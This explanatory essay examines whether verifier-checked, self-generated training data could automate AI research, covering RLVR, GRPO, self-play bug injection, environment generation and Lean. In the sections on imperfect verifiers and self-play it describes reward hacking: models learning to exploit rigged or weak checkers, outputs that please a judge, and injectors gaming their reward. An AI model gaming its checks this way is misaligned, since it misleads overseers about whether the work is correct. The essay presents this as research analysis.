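# Cheap verification and self-generated training data in the automation of AI research

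## What is the argument that AI research can supply its own training data?

Automating AI research means having AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, such as writing the training code, designing and running experiments, and deciding what to try next. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that several leading AI companies report that AI already writes most of their new code, though no system disclosed so far sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. Models would have to learn how to do the rest, and people have produced rather little material that teaches it. Some forecasters think this shortage matters less in AI research than in other fields, because a computer can check much of the work quickly and with few resources. Models could therefore make attempts and learn from the ones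 that pass.

### How models learn, and why data is scarce

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its training begins with pre-training, in which the model receives an enormous body of text and predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. Text from across the internet includes translations, computer programs and explanations of jokes, so a model that learns to predict all of it has to learn the structure of those tasks, as Minqi Jiang, then a researcher at Meta, pointed out in The Gradient's *Software²* (2023). Developers then refine the model. They may give it worked examples to imitate, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task, gets a score and becomes more likely to repeat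 whatever scored well.

People wrote most of the pre-training text, so its supply is limited by how fast people write. Jiang cited a projection that training sets would outgrow the web's supply of new high-quality material as soon as 2025. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, writes in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that limits on the quantity and quality of data already somewhat reduce the gains from scaling up pre-training. Davidson says AI progress still kept up its overall pace in 2025 because developers had new techniques such as reinforcement learning.

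AI research is also short of a particular kind of data. Code is abundant, but records of how a good researcher chose one experiment over another, or worked out that a promising result was really a bug, are much rarer. The skill behind these decisions is called research taste, which means choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting results when there is no quick way to test which choice is right.

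Synthetic data (training data that a model produced) is the obvious way to fill such gaps, and Jiang's essay is an early statement of the idea that models might come to depend on it. In ordinary software a programmer writes the instructions, while in deep learning, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named "Software 2.0" in 2017, the programmer supplies an objective and some examples, and training finds the program. In Jiang's "Software²", the system also searches for, or generates, the examples it should learn from next. Jiang argued that a model's learning will level off without this search. The essay credits older versions of the idea to the computer scientists Jürgen Schmidhuber and Jeff Clune, and it cites a then-recent finding that language models could improve by training on their own outputs, provided that something filtered those outputs for quality.

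Companies routinely train small, cheap models on the outputs of their largest ones. This use of synthetic data needs little argument, because the small model only has to get closer to the performance of a model that already exists. Improving a model with self-generated data is harder. The model produces the tasks, solutions or records of work used to train itself or its successor, and the trained model has to be better than the one that produced the data.

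### Verifiers, and the feedback loop they might drive

The filter in this process is a verifier, which is any procedure that grades an output, such as a test suite for a program, a proof checker, a benchmark score or a second model acting as judge. Kim, in *Rethinking verifiability*, distinguishes tasks that carry their own check, like a coding task that comes with test cases, from tasks that need privileged information, like a competition mathematics problem that a grader can mark only with the answer. The difference matters for self-generated data, since an answer key usually exists because someone has already solved the problem.

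In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model makes several attempts at a problem, an automatic verifier scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Davidson describes RLVR as the technique behind today's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. An RL environment consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and the verifier that scores the attempt. A trajectory is the full record of the model's steps in one attempt.

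Forecasters care about this because it could create a feedback loop. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In a software intelligence explosion, which is a more specific idea, AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems do the next round of research faster, and progress accelerates while the stock of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. Carl Shulman, who studies the prospects of advanced AI, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023 that software leads because improvements to it can run immediately on every chip already installed, whereas a better chip design helps only with chips not yet made.

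### The five premises

Advocates rarely set the whole argument out in one place. Laid end to end, it goes like this:

1. Automating AI research takes more suitable training data than people have produced.
2. Models can make attempts at research tasks cheaply.
3. Computers can check code, proofs and machine-learning experiments cheaply, meaning at a cost in time, money and labour that is small next to the cost of producing them.
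4. Training on the checked attempts makes the next model better.
5. The gains carry over to AI research as a whole.

If all five hold, the next model can attempt harder tasks, and the process repeats with little need for new human data.

Shulman gave an early version of most of this argument on the same podcast. A model writes a large number of unit tests (small programs that check whether another program works correctly) and then tries to write programs that pass them. The interpreter, which runs the code, supplies the training signal. Over time the model also gets better at identifying problems that are hard for current AI and would build the skills it lacks, so it can produce more of them. Shulman said that OpenAI will never have its employees write a billion programming problems, but that it could have AIs do it.

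Shulman's precedent was the game of Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo started from records of human games, while its successor AlphaZero started without any and learned by playing itself. This gave it games of higher quality than any human had played, and an opponent who was always its equal, which helps because a player who always wins or always loses learns little about which moves were good. But Go has fixed rules that determine who won, and many decisions in AI research have no such test, so much of the argument depends on how much of AI research can be checked.

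The least controversial part of the argument is that models can make attempts cheaply, at least for short programs and mathematics. An attempt that involves training a new model costs as much as that training. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* points out that in many domains it is easier to judge quality, even roughly, than to produce it, so a developer can generate many outputs and select among them. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in fifty tries, five hundred tries and a reliable check will yield about ten correct solutions to train on. Without the check, the developer would also be training on about 490 wrong answers. Models that learn from their own unfiltered outputs over several generations can lose quality and variety, which researchers call model collapse.

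The premise that the gains carry over to AI research as a whole gets less attention than it deserves. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* is unusually open about what one has to assume, which is that AI research consists largely of tasks such as optimising complex software, designing and testing training experiments and building interfaces, and that much of this reduces to software engineering. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes a similar view of science in general, writing in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) that much of it is choosing a direction in which to gather evidence, running the experiments and sanity-checking the results, and that AI systems are improving at these skills. Charles Foster of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, is more cautious. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Foster describes one benchmark of self-contained,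 easily checked tasks as an early warning sign, because there is "a big gap" between it and what AI research would require.

### The verifier's law

The best-known general statement of the link between checking and training is the "verifier's law", which the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025). According to the law, the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. Wei goes further and predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

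Wei starts by observing that checking a solution can take far more or far less work than finding one. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Some claims take much longer to test than to make. For example, a diet can be proposed in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

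Five conditions make a task verifiable in Wei's sense. First, there is an objective truth, so everyone agrees what a good solution is. Second, checking a solution takes only seconds. Third, many solutions can be checked at the same time. Fourth, checking has low noise, meaning the verdict tracks the solution's real quality as closely as possible. Fifth, the reward is graded, so solutions to the same problem can be ranked instead of just passed or failed. When these conditions hold, training can take many steps and get a lot of information from each, which Wei thinks is the basic reason verifiability matters so much.

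Making a program run faster without changing its output meets all five conditions. A month-long training run fails the speed condition. A choice between two research programmes fails the objective truth condition, because good researchers disagree about what would count as a right answer.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has by now solved most of them. This support is weaker than it looks because, as Wei also remarks, a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify tasks to compare with. The evidence fits the claim that AI solves tasks that are easy to verify, but it is little evidence of how steeply training gets harder as verification does, so the word "proportional" is best read loosely.

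The essay is more useful for AI research where it explains how people can make checking easier. Someone writes an answer key in advance, or enough test cases to cover the ways a program could go wrong, and each check then takes almost no effort. The effort shifts to whoever writes the tests, who has to use judgement. Alperen Keles, whose writing on verification Wei recommends, doubts that any two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system, so a program that passes has met one person's idea of what correct means.

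### Who makes the argument, and how strongly

In July 2026, Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reported the optimists' view that automating AI's own software research is the relatively easy stage, because code is verifiable and the experts are "all right at hand". In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the blogger invertedpassion (2026) explains that to build an RL environment for a cross-border leveraged buyout, a data company has to hire someone who does such deals to design a simulated office, with its documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. By contrast, an AI company that wants environments for AI research already employs the specialists. Because the research happens in-house, the company can also watch its models fail at the real job and write new tests and demonstrations based on those failures.

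I think — more precisely, the optimists' own wording suggests — 

that people stay in the supply chain, at least at first. Having experts down the corridor lets a company produce data quickly, which is different from models producing it alone. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds RL environments for several frontier developers, told Transformer that human expertise heavily limits the work. Environments that train models to resist prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in the material a model reads) need specialists in attacking AI systems, and there are only so many of those to hire.

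Some people make this claim much more strongly than others. Richard Socher, the chief executive of You.com, said "AI is code, and AI can code" in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026), while he was raising hundreds of millions of dollars for a start-up based on the idea. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, its researcher Sébastien Bubeck said that the model "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop" in which each model helps generate data for the next. Clark goes further, writing that the takeoff towards fully automated AI research is already happening. All three have a commercial interest in being believed. Davidson, who doesn't sell models, expects a shortage of data to slow a software intelligence explosion but not to stop it from accelerating.

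Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, rejects the optimists' starting point. AI research involves many skills besides writing code, such as research taste, coordinating dozens of parallel projects and running enormous computing clusters. Reed told Transformer that the need for data to learn these skills will delay an intelligence explosion, and that much of this data doesn't exist yet because it is people's tacit knowledge or depends on studies that nobody has run.

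Recent evidence of acceleration doesn't settle this dispute. According to Salvaggio's summary of a November 2026 METR report commissioned by Anthropic, Anthropic's benchmark scores rose in one year by as much as would previously have taken two. METR attributed 80% of the speed-up, "with substantial uncertainty", to AI assistance in developing code. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, and was about to sell shares to the public. Even if the estimate is accurate, it concerns AI as a programming assistant, and a company could get that speed-up without any self-generated training data.

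### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who say that AI can make its own training data may mean any of three things, which correspond to the three phases into which Davidson divides future progress. They may mean that such data will help in the first phase, scaling up until AI matches humans at AI research. They may mean that it will keep progress going in the second phase, a software intelligence explosion, after models have passed the best human work and have no better examples to copy. Or they may mean that it will help in the third phase, broad deployment, by spreading skill to the rest of the economy, such as law offices, hospitals and factories.

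Evidence for one of these can give almost no support to another. A model that learns to write excellent code from tests it wrote itself has moved towards human level at part of AI research. But if it modelled those tests on software that people built, we learn little from its success about what happens once no such software is left to imitate. Davidson thinks the need for data could significantly delay human-level AI research, but is much less worried that it would halt progress after that.

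The five premises concern whether AI can reach and surpass human level at AI research. Whether the resulting skill would spread through the economy is a separate dispute, mostly about how much real-world data a model would need. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of self-play. Self-driving cars, by contrast, have taken decades because safety and practical constraints limit how quickly each round of learning can happen on a road, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in a case study that Transformer cites.

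## How does a check turn a model's own attempts into useful training data?

Developers choose a task, have the model attempt it many times, and run a verifier on every attempt. They keep the attempts that pass, or give them more weight, and train the model on the result. They then repeat the process with the updated model.

A model can make many different attempts at the same task because it picks each token partly at random, favouring those with a high probability. An unusual early choice, such as trying small cases before looking for a general proof, can change the rest of the attempt.

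The Chinese company DeepSeek used this loop to train R1-Zero, a model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts in 10,400 steps. A program checked the model's final answers to mathematics problems against an answer key and ran its code against test cases. The model also got credit for laying out its reasoning and answer in the right format, but nobody graded the reasoning itself. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The questions and answer key came from outside the model, but the model produced the worked reasoning, which developers would otherwise have needed people to write.

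### Keeping only the attempts that pass

The simplest way to use the grades is rejection sampling. The developer discards every attempt the verifier rejects and trains the model to imitate the rest, as if a person had written them. DeepSeek did this after R1-Zero, while developing the more polished R1. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the dataset had about 800,000 samples, some of them unrelated to reasoning.

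Rejection sampling tends to produce too much data about easy tasks. If a model solves one task in 60 of 64 attempts and another in 1 of 64, the developer gets 60 examples of the first task, which the model can already do, and only one of the second, which it mostly can't. Capping the number of examples per task helps, but imitating the successes still makes no use of the failures, which contain information about what to avoid.

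A stricter filter doesn't always produce a better model. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) examines this in linear regression, where the model is a set of fitted coefficients. The model generates data points with added noise, a verifier measures their error against the truth and accepts those below a threshold, and the model is retrained on the accepted points. A tighter threshold makes the accepted data more accurate, but it also leaves fewer points and changes which ones are kept. When the model's original errors are large relative to the added noise, the accepted points tend to be ones it already fitted well. When retraining updates only some of the coefficients, tightening the threshold can first lower the overall error and then raise it. Language models are far more complicated, but a similar trade-off seems likely, since a filter that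 passes only safe, familiar solutions would leave accurate data from which the model could learn little.

### Comparing attempts with one another

RLVR uses the failures too. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives each attempt a number called its advantage:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at the same task. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

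If two of eight attempts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58. The advantages add up to zero, so training shifts probability from the six wrong attempts to the two correct ones.

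Rarer outcomes get advantages of larger magnitude. If only one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.65, and if only one is wrong, its advantage is about −2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists this among the algorithm's biases, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. When the verifier grades only the final answer, every token in an attempt also gets the same advantage, so a correct solution reinforces any pointless detours it contains. Training needs many attempts to separate the steps that help from the incidental ones.

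If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model then learns nothing from the task, even though the developer has paid for eight attempts and eight checks.

This wastes a lot of computation in practice. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University found in *DAPO* (2025) that the number of tasks the model always solved kept growing during training, which left fewer useful tasks in each batch. They discarded tasks with a success rate of 0% or 100% and drew new ones until the batch was full. Adding this step raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50. It was the last of several changes the team added one after another to a single model, so the eight points are only a rough guide to its effect elsewhere.

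Discarding tasks doesn't help a model learn the hard ones. With 16 attempts per task, a model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail every attempt on about 44% of tasks. At a success rate of 0.1%, this rises to about 98%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that making a fixed number of attempts and discarding tasks therefore biases training towards problems of medium difficulty, and proposes varying the number of attempts from task to task. But at a success rate of 0.1%, it takes about a thousand attempts on average to find one success. That is practical for a short program, but probably not if each attempt involves training another model.

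The difficulty of the tasks has to keep pace with the model's ability. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) automated this for puzzles by having a language model write small Python environments, each with a problem generator, a difficulty setting and a verifier. They asked for eight environments for each of about 100 keywords, and 418 were left after filtering. The last filter removed environments where a higher difficulty setting didn't reliably lower the success rate, often because the model always succeeded or always failed. One of the remaining puzzles asks for the path with the lowest total across a grid of numbers. Making it harder only takes a bigger grid, but it's much less obvious how to make a research question slightly harder.

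### What the check adds

A model can learn from its own outputs when a check identifies which ones are right. The check adds information the model lacked, even though the content of the outputs was in some sense already in the model.

Suppose each of a model's attempts at a problem has a 1 in 64 chance of being correct, and the verifier is perfect. An attempt that passes the check is then certain to be correct. Going from 1 in 64 to certainty takes 6 bits of information. One bit is the answer to a question with two equally likely answers, so each bit halves the possibilities, and halving 64 six times gives 1. This information wasn't in the model, or the model would have given the correct attempt a higher probability. It came from the answer key, or from the computer that ran the program.

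Training on the accepted attempt brings the model's typical attempt closer to what used to be its best of 64. If the improvement carries over to other problems, some that it couldn't solve before will now be solvable once in 64 attempts, so the developer can run the loop again.

Six bits is very little compared with a worked solution that may run to thousands of tokens, and nearly all of the solution's content still comes from the model. This limits the loop, because the verifier has nothing to accept if the solution depends on an idea that the model never produces.

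A higher benchmark score doesn't prove that the check caused the improvement, though. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, includes an experiment in which researchers trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so most of the 29.1-point gain must have come from something else.

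Researchers disagree about what caused the gains. One explanation is that a detail of the training algorithm amplified habits the model already had. Another is that the model had seen the benchmark during pre-training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reconstructed the rest for about 55% of them, compared with about 4% for a Llama model. A third explanation is the strength of the starting model. The method did little for models from other families, or made them worse, and the gains largely vanished on a newer competition. This affects how much to trust the rest of the literature, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model use one from the Qwen family.

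### When the verifier makes mistakes

Real verifiers reject some correct attempts (false negatives), so the developer loses useful examples, and accept some wrong attempts (false positives), which the developer then trains on. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the rates of these two errors separately because they do different kinds of damage.

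Let p be the model's success rate, a the true-positive rate (the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts) and b the false-positive rate (the share of wrong attempts that it accepts). Then the share of the accepted data that is correct is:

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct attempts and 2% of wrong ones. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, then out of 100,000 attempts the verifier accepts 4,750 correct ones and 1,900 wrong ones, so about 71% of the accepted data is correct. If the model succeeds 0.1% of the time, the same verifier accepts 95 correct attempts and 1,998 wrong ones, so only about 4.5% of the accepted data is correct. The share falls because wrong attempts now outnumber correct ones by 999 to 1, so accepting even 2% of them lets in far more wrong attempts than correct ones.

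| Model's success rate | Accepted data that is correct, if 2% of wrong attempts pass | Accepted data that is correct, if 0.01% of wrong attempts pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 71% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 32% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 4.5% | 90% |

On these numbers, a verifier that works well on routine tasks could be nearly useless on tasks at the edge of the model's ability, which are the ones that would improve the model. To get data that is 90% correct at a success rate of 0.1%, the developer needs a false-positive rate about two hundred times lower.

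Verifiers differ widely in how often they accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500 a rule-based answer checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones. A language model acting as judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If the judge made errors at the same rates on problems that a model solves 5% of the time, about 12% of the accepted answers would be correct. For code, gaps in a test suite can let wrong programs pass.

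The verifier's error rates may also rise as the model improves. In one study from the same survey, a verifier that worked without a reference answer rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. It also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A formula with fixed values of a and b therefore probably overestimates how well verifiers work at the frontier.

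In another respect, the formula understates the value of the filtered data. Even if only 4.5% of that data is correct, that is 45 times the share in the model's unfiltered attempts. Suppose the verifier's mistakes are random, so that each wrong attempt has the same 2% chance of passing, and suppose training makes the model reproduce the accepted data exactly. The success rate then rises from 0.1% to 4.5% after one round, about 69% after two, and about 99% after three.

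Suppose instead that the 2% of wrong attempts that pass the verifier all use the same trick, and that the trick always passes. After one round, 4.5% of the model's attempts are correct and the rest use the trick. In the next round the verifier accepts more than 99% of attempts, so the developer sees a near-perfect score, while the true success rate stays at about 4%. This is reward hacking, and more rounds of training won't fix it.

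The experiments that Gupta and Joshi survey fit this picture fairly well. When researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions at random, one model still improved from about 5% to 72% on MATH-500, four points below its result with clean rewards. In theory, such random errors multiply the learning signal by a − b, which is 0.93 for the verifier in the example, and learning stops only when a verifier is as likely to accept a wrong attempt as a correct one. However, one Llama model collapsed when researchers flipped 30% of the rewards.

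Errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more harm. In an arithmetic experiment, researchers rigged the checker to accept any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. Models can also learn to exploit a checker that nobody has rigged. One group trained a model against a language-model judge that tended to approve responses with a promising opening, and 94% of the model's outputs ended up containing only the phrase "Thought Process:". DeepSeek avoided neural judges for its reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training.

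The false-positive rate that a developer measures before training matters less than whether the model can find a wrong answer that reliably passes the check. That's harder to measure in advance, because the model searches for such answers during training.

### Is checking easier than producing?

So far the verifier has mostly been outside the model, such as an answer key or a test suite. If models could check their own work well enough, developers could run the loop on tasks that have no external verifier, and the argument for self-generated data would be much stronger.

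*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that generates answers, grades them itself, filters or reweights them by those grades, and then trains on the result. Its central quantity is the generation-verification gap, which is how much better the filtered answers are, on average, than the unfiltered ones. If the gap is zero, the model's grades don't help identify its better answers, and training on the filtered answers won't help.

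The gap depends heavily on the task. In *Mind the Gap* it was close to zero for trivia questions, which makes sense, since a model that hasn't learned a fact has no good way to check an answer that depends on it. On Sudoku, only the largest models improved. A few lines of code can easily check a completed grid, but a small language model that checks it by reading may make as many mistakes as it did when filling it in. Where self-checking did work, the gains levelled off after two or three rounds and the answers became less varied. The experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and the Sudoku result suggests that stronger models would do better, but it's unclear how much better.

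*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to produce better answers does not naturally make it better at judging them, even on the same task. A developer who relies on self-checking may therefore have to train that skill separately. The paper also found that training a model only to judge its answers improves the answers themselves.

A model can also write the check as code for a computer to run. In their puzzle environments, He and colleagues found that training with code verifiers raised the model's score on a reasoning benchmark by 14% relative to its starting score, while training on solutions written by a language model, without code or a verifier, raised it by 4%. The same language model wrote both the verifiers and the solutions, so the difference is some evidence that it was better at specifying a check than at solving the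 puzzles. But it was larger than the model being trained, so this isn't a clean case of a model improving itself.

A more basic dispute is whether checking is easier than producing at all. People who think it is often cite NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. Sceptics in the online debate among AI safety researchers reply that this proves less than it seems to, because NP contains only problems that are easy to check in the first place. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop. Multiplying two large primes is also easy, while confirming that a large number is the product of exactly two primes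 may require factoring it.

The main reply is that nobody needs a procedure that works for every case. A developer who asks for a program that stops can reject any program whose behaviour is unclear and ask for another, or demand a proof along with the program. Whoever multiplied the primes to get the large number can provide them. This reply is strong for training data because developers choose which tasks to include, and rejecting a correct but obscure solution loses only one example, as long as the model produces enough clear ones.

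The sceptics' better argument is that rejecting unclear work doesn't protect a developer from an adversary, who will produce work that looks fine to the checker. Their usual example is secure software. It's usually easy to confirm that a specific security hole is real once a reviewer points to it, but very hard to confirm that a program has none. The optimists answer that this still helps, because developers can have AI systems search for holes and then check each claim. The sceptics respond that developers can fix every reported hole and still not know whether any are left.

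Reinforcement learning searches for outputs that pass the check, and it rewards an output with an undetected flaw as much as a correct one. If a flaw takes more work to avoid than to hide, training may find the flawed version first. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

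## How far has self-generated data carried coding and mathematics?

It is usually much easier to break a working program than to repair a broken one. This gives developers a cheap source of practice problems, because whoever deletes a function from a working program already has the correct answer. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, built a training loop on this idea, in which a language model plants bugs in real software and learns to fix them. (Yuxiang Wei, the first author, isn't the Jason Wei who proposed the verifier's law.)

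### Planting bugs in order to fix them

One model plays two roles, an injector that plants bugs and a solver that repairs them. It works on a repository, which is the collection of source code, tests and past changes that makes up a software project. Nobody tells the model how to run the tests or what the project does. One round goes like this:

1. The injector explores the repository, works out how to run its tests, and writes one script that runs them and another that records which ones pass.
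2. It damages the code, either by deleting large pieces of it or by undoing past changes that it finds in the project's history.
3. It deletes or weakens some of the tests that would have caught the damage.
4. A program checks the result. The chosen tests have to pass on the original code, enough of them have to fail on the damaged code, and restoring any one damaged file has to make at least one failing test pass.
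5. The solver receives the damaged code. It also receives the missing tests, which tell it what the code is supposed to do, and it edits the code until it thinks the repair is finished.
6. The program puts the original test files back and runs them. The solver scores +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

Training then updates the model on its work in both roles. If a repair fails, the solver's failed attempt becomes a new bug to fix. Such bugs resemble programmers' mistakes more than a missing block of code does.

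The injector's reward depends on how hard its bug turned out to be. It scores −1 if the bug fails the checks in step 4, and −0.8 if the solver's eight attempts all succeed or all fail. Otherwise it scores:

r = 1 − 1.8s

Here s is the share of attempts that succeed. The injector's reward is 0.775 for a bug that the solver fixes once in eight attempts, and 0.1 for one that it fixes four times. Wei and colleagues calculate that the injector's best target is a success rate of around 20%, which is higher than one in eight. If the solver's true chance of success is one in eight, all eight attempts will fail about 34% of the time, and the injector's reward will then be −0.8.

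When the researchers rewarded the injector only for passing the checks, the trained model was almost as good, probably because a success rate from eight attempts is too noisy to learn much from. The type of bug mattered more. An injector told only to "introduce a bug" tended to make one-line changes, like setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and these taught the solver least. The solver also did worse when it trained on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier rounds than when the injector kept learning alongside it.

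For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of the same model in the same repositories, using problem descriptions and tests that people had written or curated. Self-play beat this baseline throughout training. It raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues screened by people, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Both benchmarks describe each problem in ordinary English, which the solver never saw during self-play, so its skill carried over to a format it hadn't practised. The lead over the baseline is less certain than the gain from self-play, because scores on SWE-bench Verified have a standard error of about two points. The run also lasted only 150 training steps, which gives little evidence of where the gains would level off.

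The model made its own tasks, but people had made nearly everything that determined the right answers. They wrote the original code, the past changes that the injector undoes, and the tests that determine whether a repair is correct (the injector can only choose among existing test files). The experiment is good evidence that companies can get far more training exercises from existing software than people have made from it, but much weaker evidence that models can learn to write better software than anything people have written.

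This kind of self-play may also not improve the solver indefinitely. In Go, the only way to keep winning is to play better, but an injector that is rewarded most when the solver succeeds about 20% of the time has easier options. It could hide a function that makes the program fail at random four times in five, and scramble the rest of the code so thoroughly that the solver never finds it. The injector would then keep earning the maximum reward while the solver learned nothing. It could also test only one narrow skill, such as multiplying numbers by hand, and keep making the numbers longer.

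Wei and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the self-play fairly shallow, with an injector that draws on a wide range of real repositories and stays close to its original instructions. AlphaZero, by contrast, got its strength from playing as deeply as it could, so the recommendation is awkward for anyone who hopes such a loop will eventually run without human material.

### Starting with less human material

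Absolute Zero, another system from 2025, trains without the repositories. A single model proposes coding problems that are likely to help it learn and then solves them, and a Python interpreter runs the code to provide feedback. Wei and colleagues find its results impressive but doubt that the approach can go very far. They compare it to a person who can only interact with a Python interpreter. That person could learn every intricacy of Python, but not the knowledge that programmers have put into real projects, because that knowledge doesn't follow from the rules of the language.

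RESYN (He et al.), the system that wrote its own puzzle environments, starts from a list of keywords. Training on about 16,000 of its puzzles raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 types of reasoning task, from 65.9 to 75.2. The model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition also rose, from 9.8 to 14.0, although the researchers provided no mathematics data. For the same number of puzzles, drawing them from more environments gave better results, so variety seems to matter as well as quantity.

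These gains are real but hard to interpret. Many of the keywords came from a language model that had seen one problem from each category of Big-Bench Hard, so the puzzles lean towards what that benchmark measures. A keyword of one or two words is unlikely to leak an answer, though. The trained model is also a Qwen model, and some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when their rewards are random.

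The puzzles have another limit. In the grid puzzle, the verifier uses a standard algorithm to find the path with the lowest total weight and compares the model's answer with it. The model is learning to reason its way to an answer that a few lines of code could already compute. That is useful practice, but nobody has an algorithm that computes the answer to an open research question.

*Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write entire environments. The method starts with 100 existing tasks that an AI agent performs on the command line, such as repairing a configuration file. The model in training attempts each task, which gives an estimate of the model's success rate. A selection rule then decides whether to make the task harder, easier, or different but about as difficult, aiming for a success rate near 50%. Another step rewrites the instructions, data files, reference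 solution, tests and software container together. The new environment enters training only if its reference solution passes its tests.

Training on 100 of these environments raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 40.0% to 49.2% on a benchmark of terminal tasks, and from 73.4% to 77.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Training on tasks written with simpler recipes, but put through the same final check, raised the terminal score to 46.8% at best. Most of the gain on that benchmark therefore came from using checked environments, and at most 2.4 points came from choosing their difficulty carefully. Each accepted environment took about three attempts and 29,000 tokens to produce, which costs far less than an hour of an engineer's time.

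If a model writes both the reference solution and the tests, passing the final check shows only that they agree with each other. Suppose the task is to merge two log files in order of time, and the model doesn't account for the files using different time zones. The solution and the tests can then contain the same mistake, and the environment will enter training with a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues describe the check as certifying that a task is internally consistent.

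| System | What people supply | What models produce | What decides whether an attempt is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play SWE-RL | Real repositories, with their tests and history | Bugs and repairs | Tests that people wrote |
| Absolute Zero | The Python interpreter | Coding problems and solutions | The result of running the code |
| RESYN | Keywords and benchmark examples that suggest them | Puzzle generators and verifiers | Code that a larger model wrote |
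| Envs-FORGE | 100 existing terminal tasks | Whole environments, including reference solutions | Tests that a model wrote |

The size of the gains doesn't show which approach is best, because the experiments used different models and benchmarks. Every model had learned from an enormous amount of human writing and code before the experiment began.

### What a proof checker can and can't check

Mathematics has a nearly ideal verifier. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems, and rejects any proof with a gap, however persuasive it looks.

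This nearly eliminates false positives, so the accepted proofs stay correct even when the model succeeds only once in a million attempts. Lean also doesn't need an answer key. A model could state new theorems, try to prove them and train on the proofs that pass, including proofs that no person has found. Optimists about self-generated data often have something like this in mind, and Transformer uses a similar example, in which AI writes many mathematics problems and keeps the ones that pass a check. Lean falls short on one of Jason Wei's five conditions because it can only pass or fail a proof. A proof missing one step scores no better than nonsense unless the developer adds some measure of partial progress.

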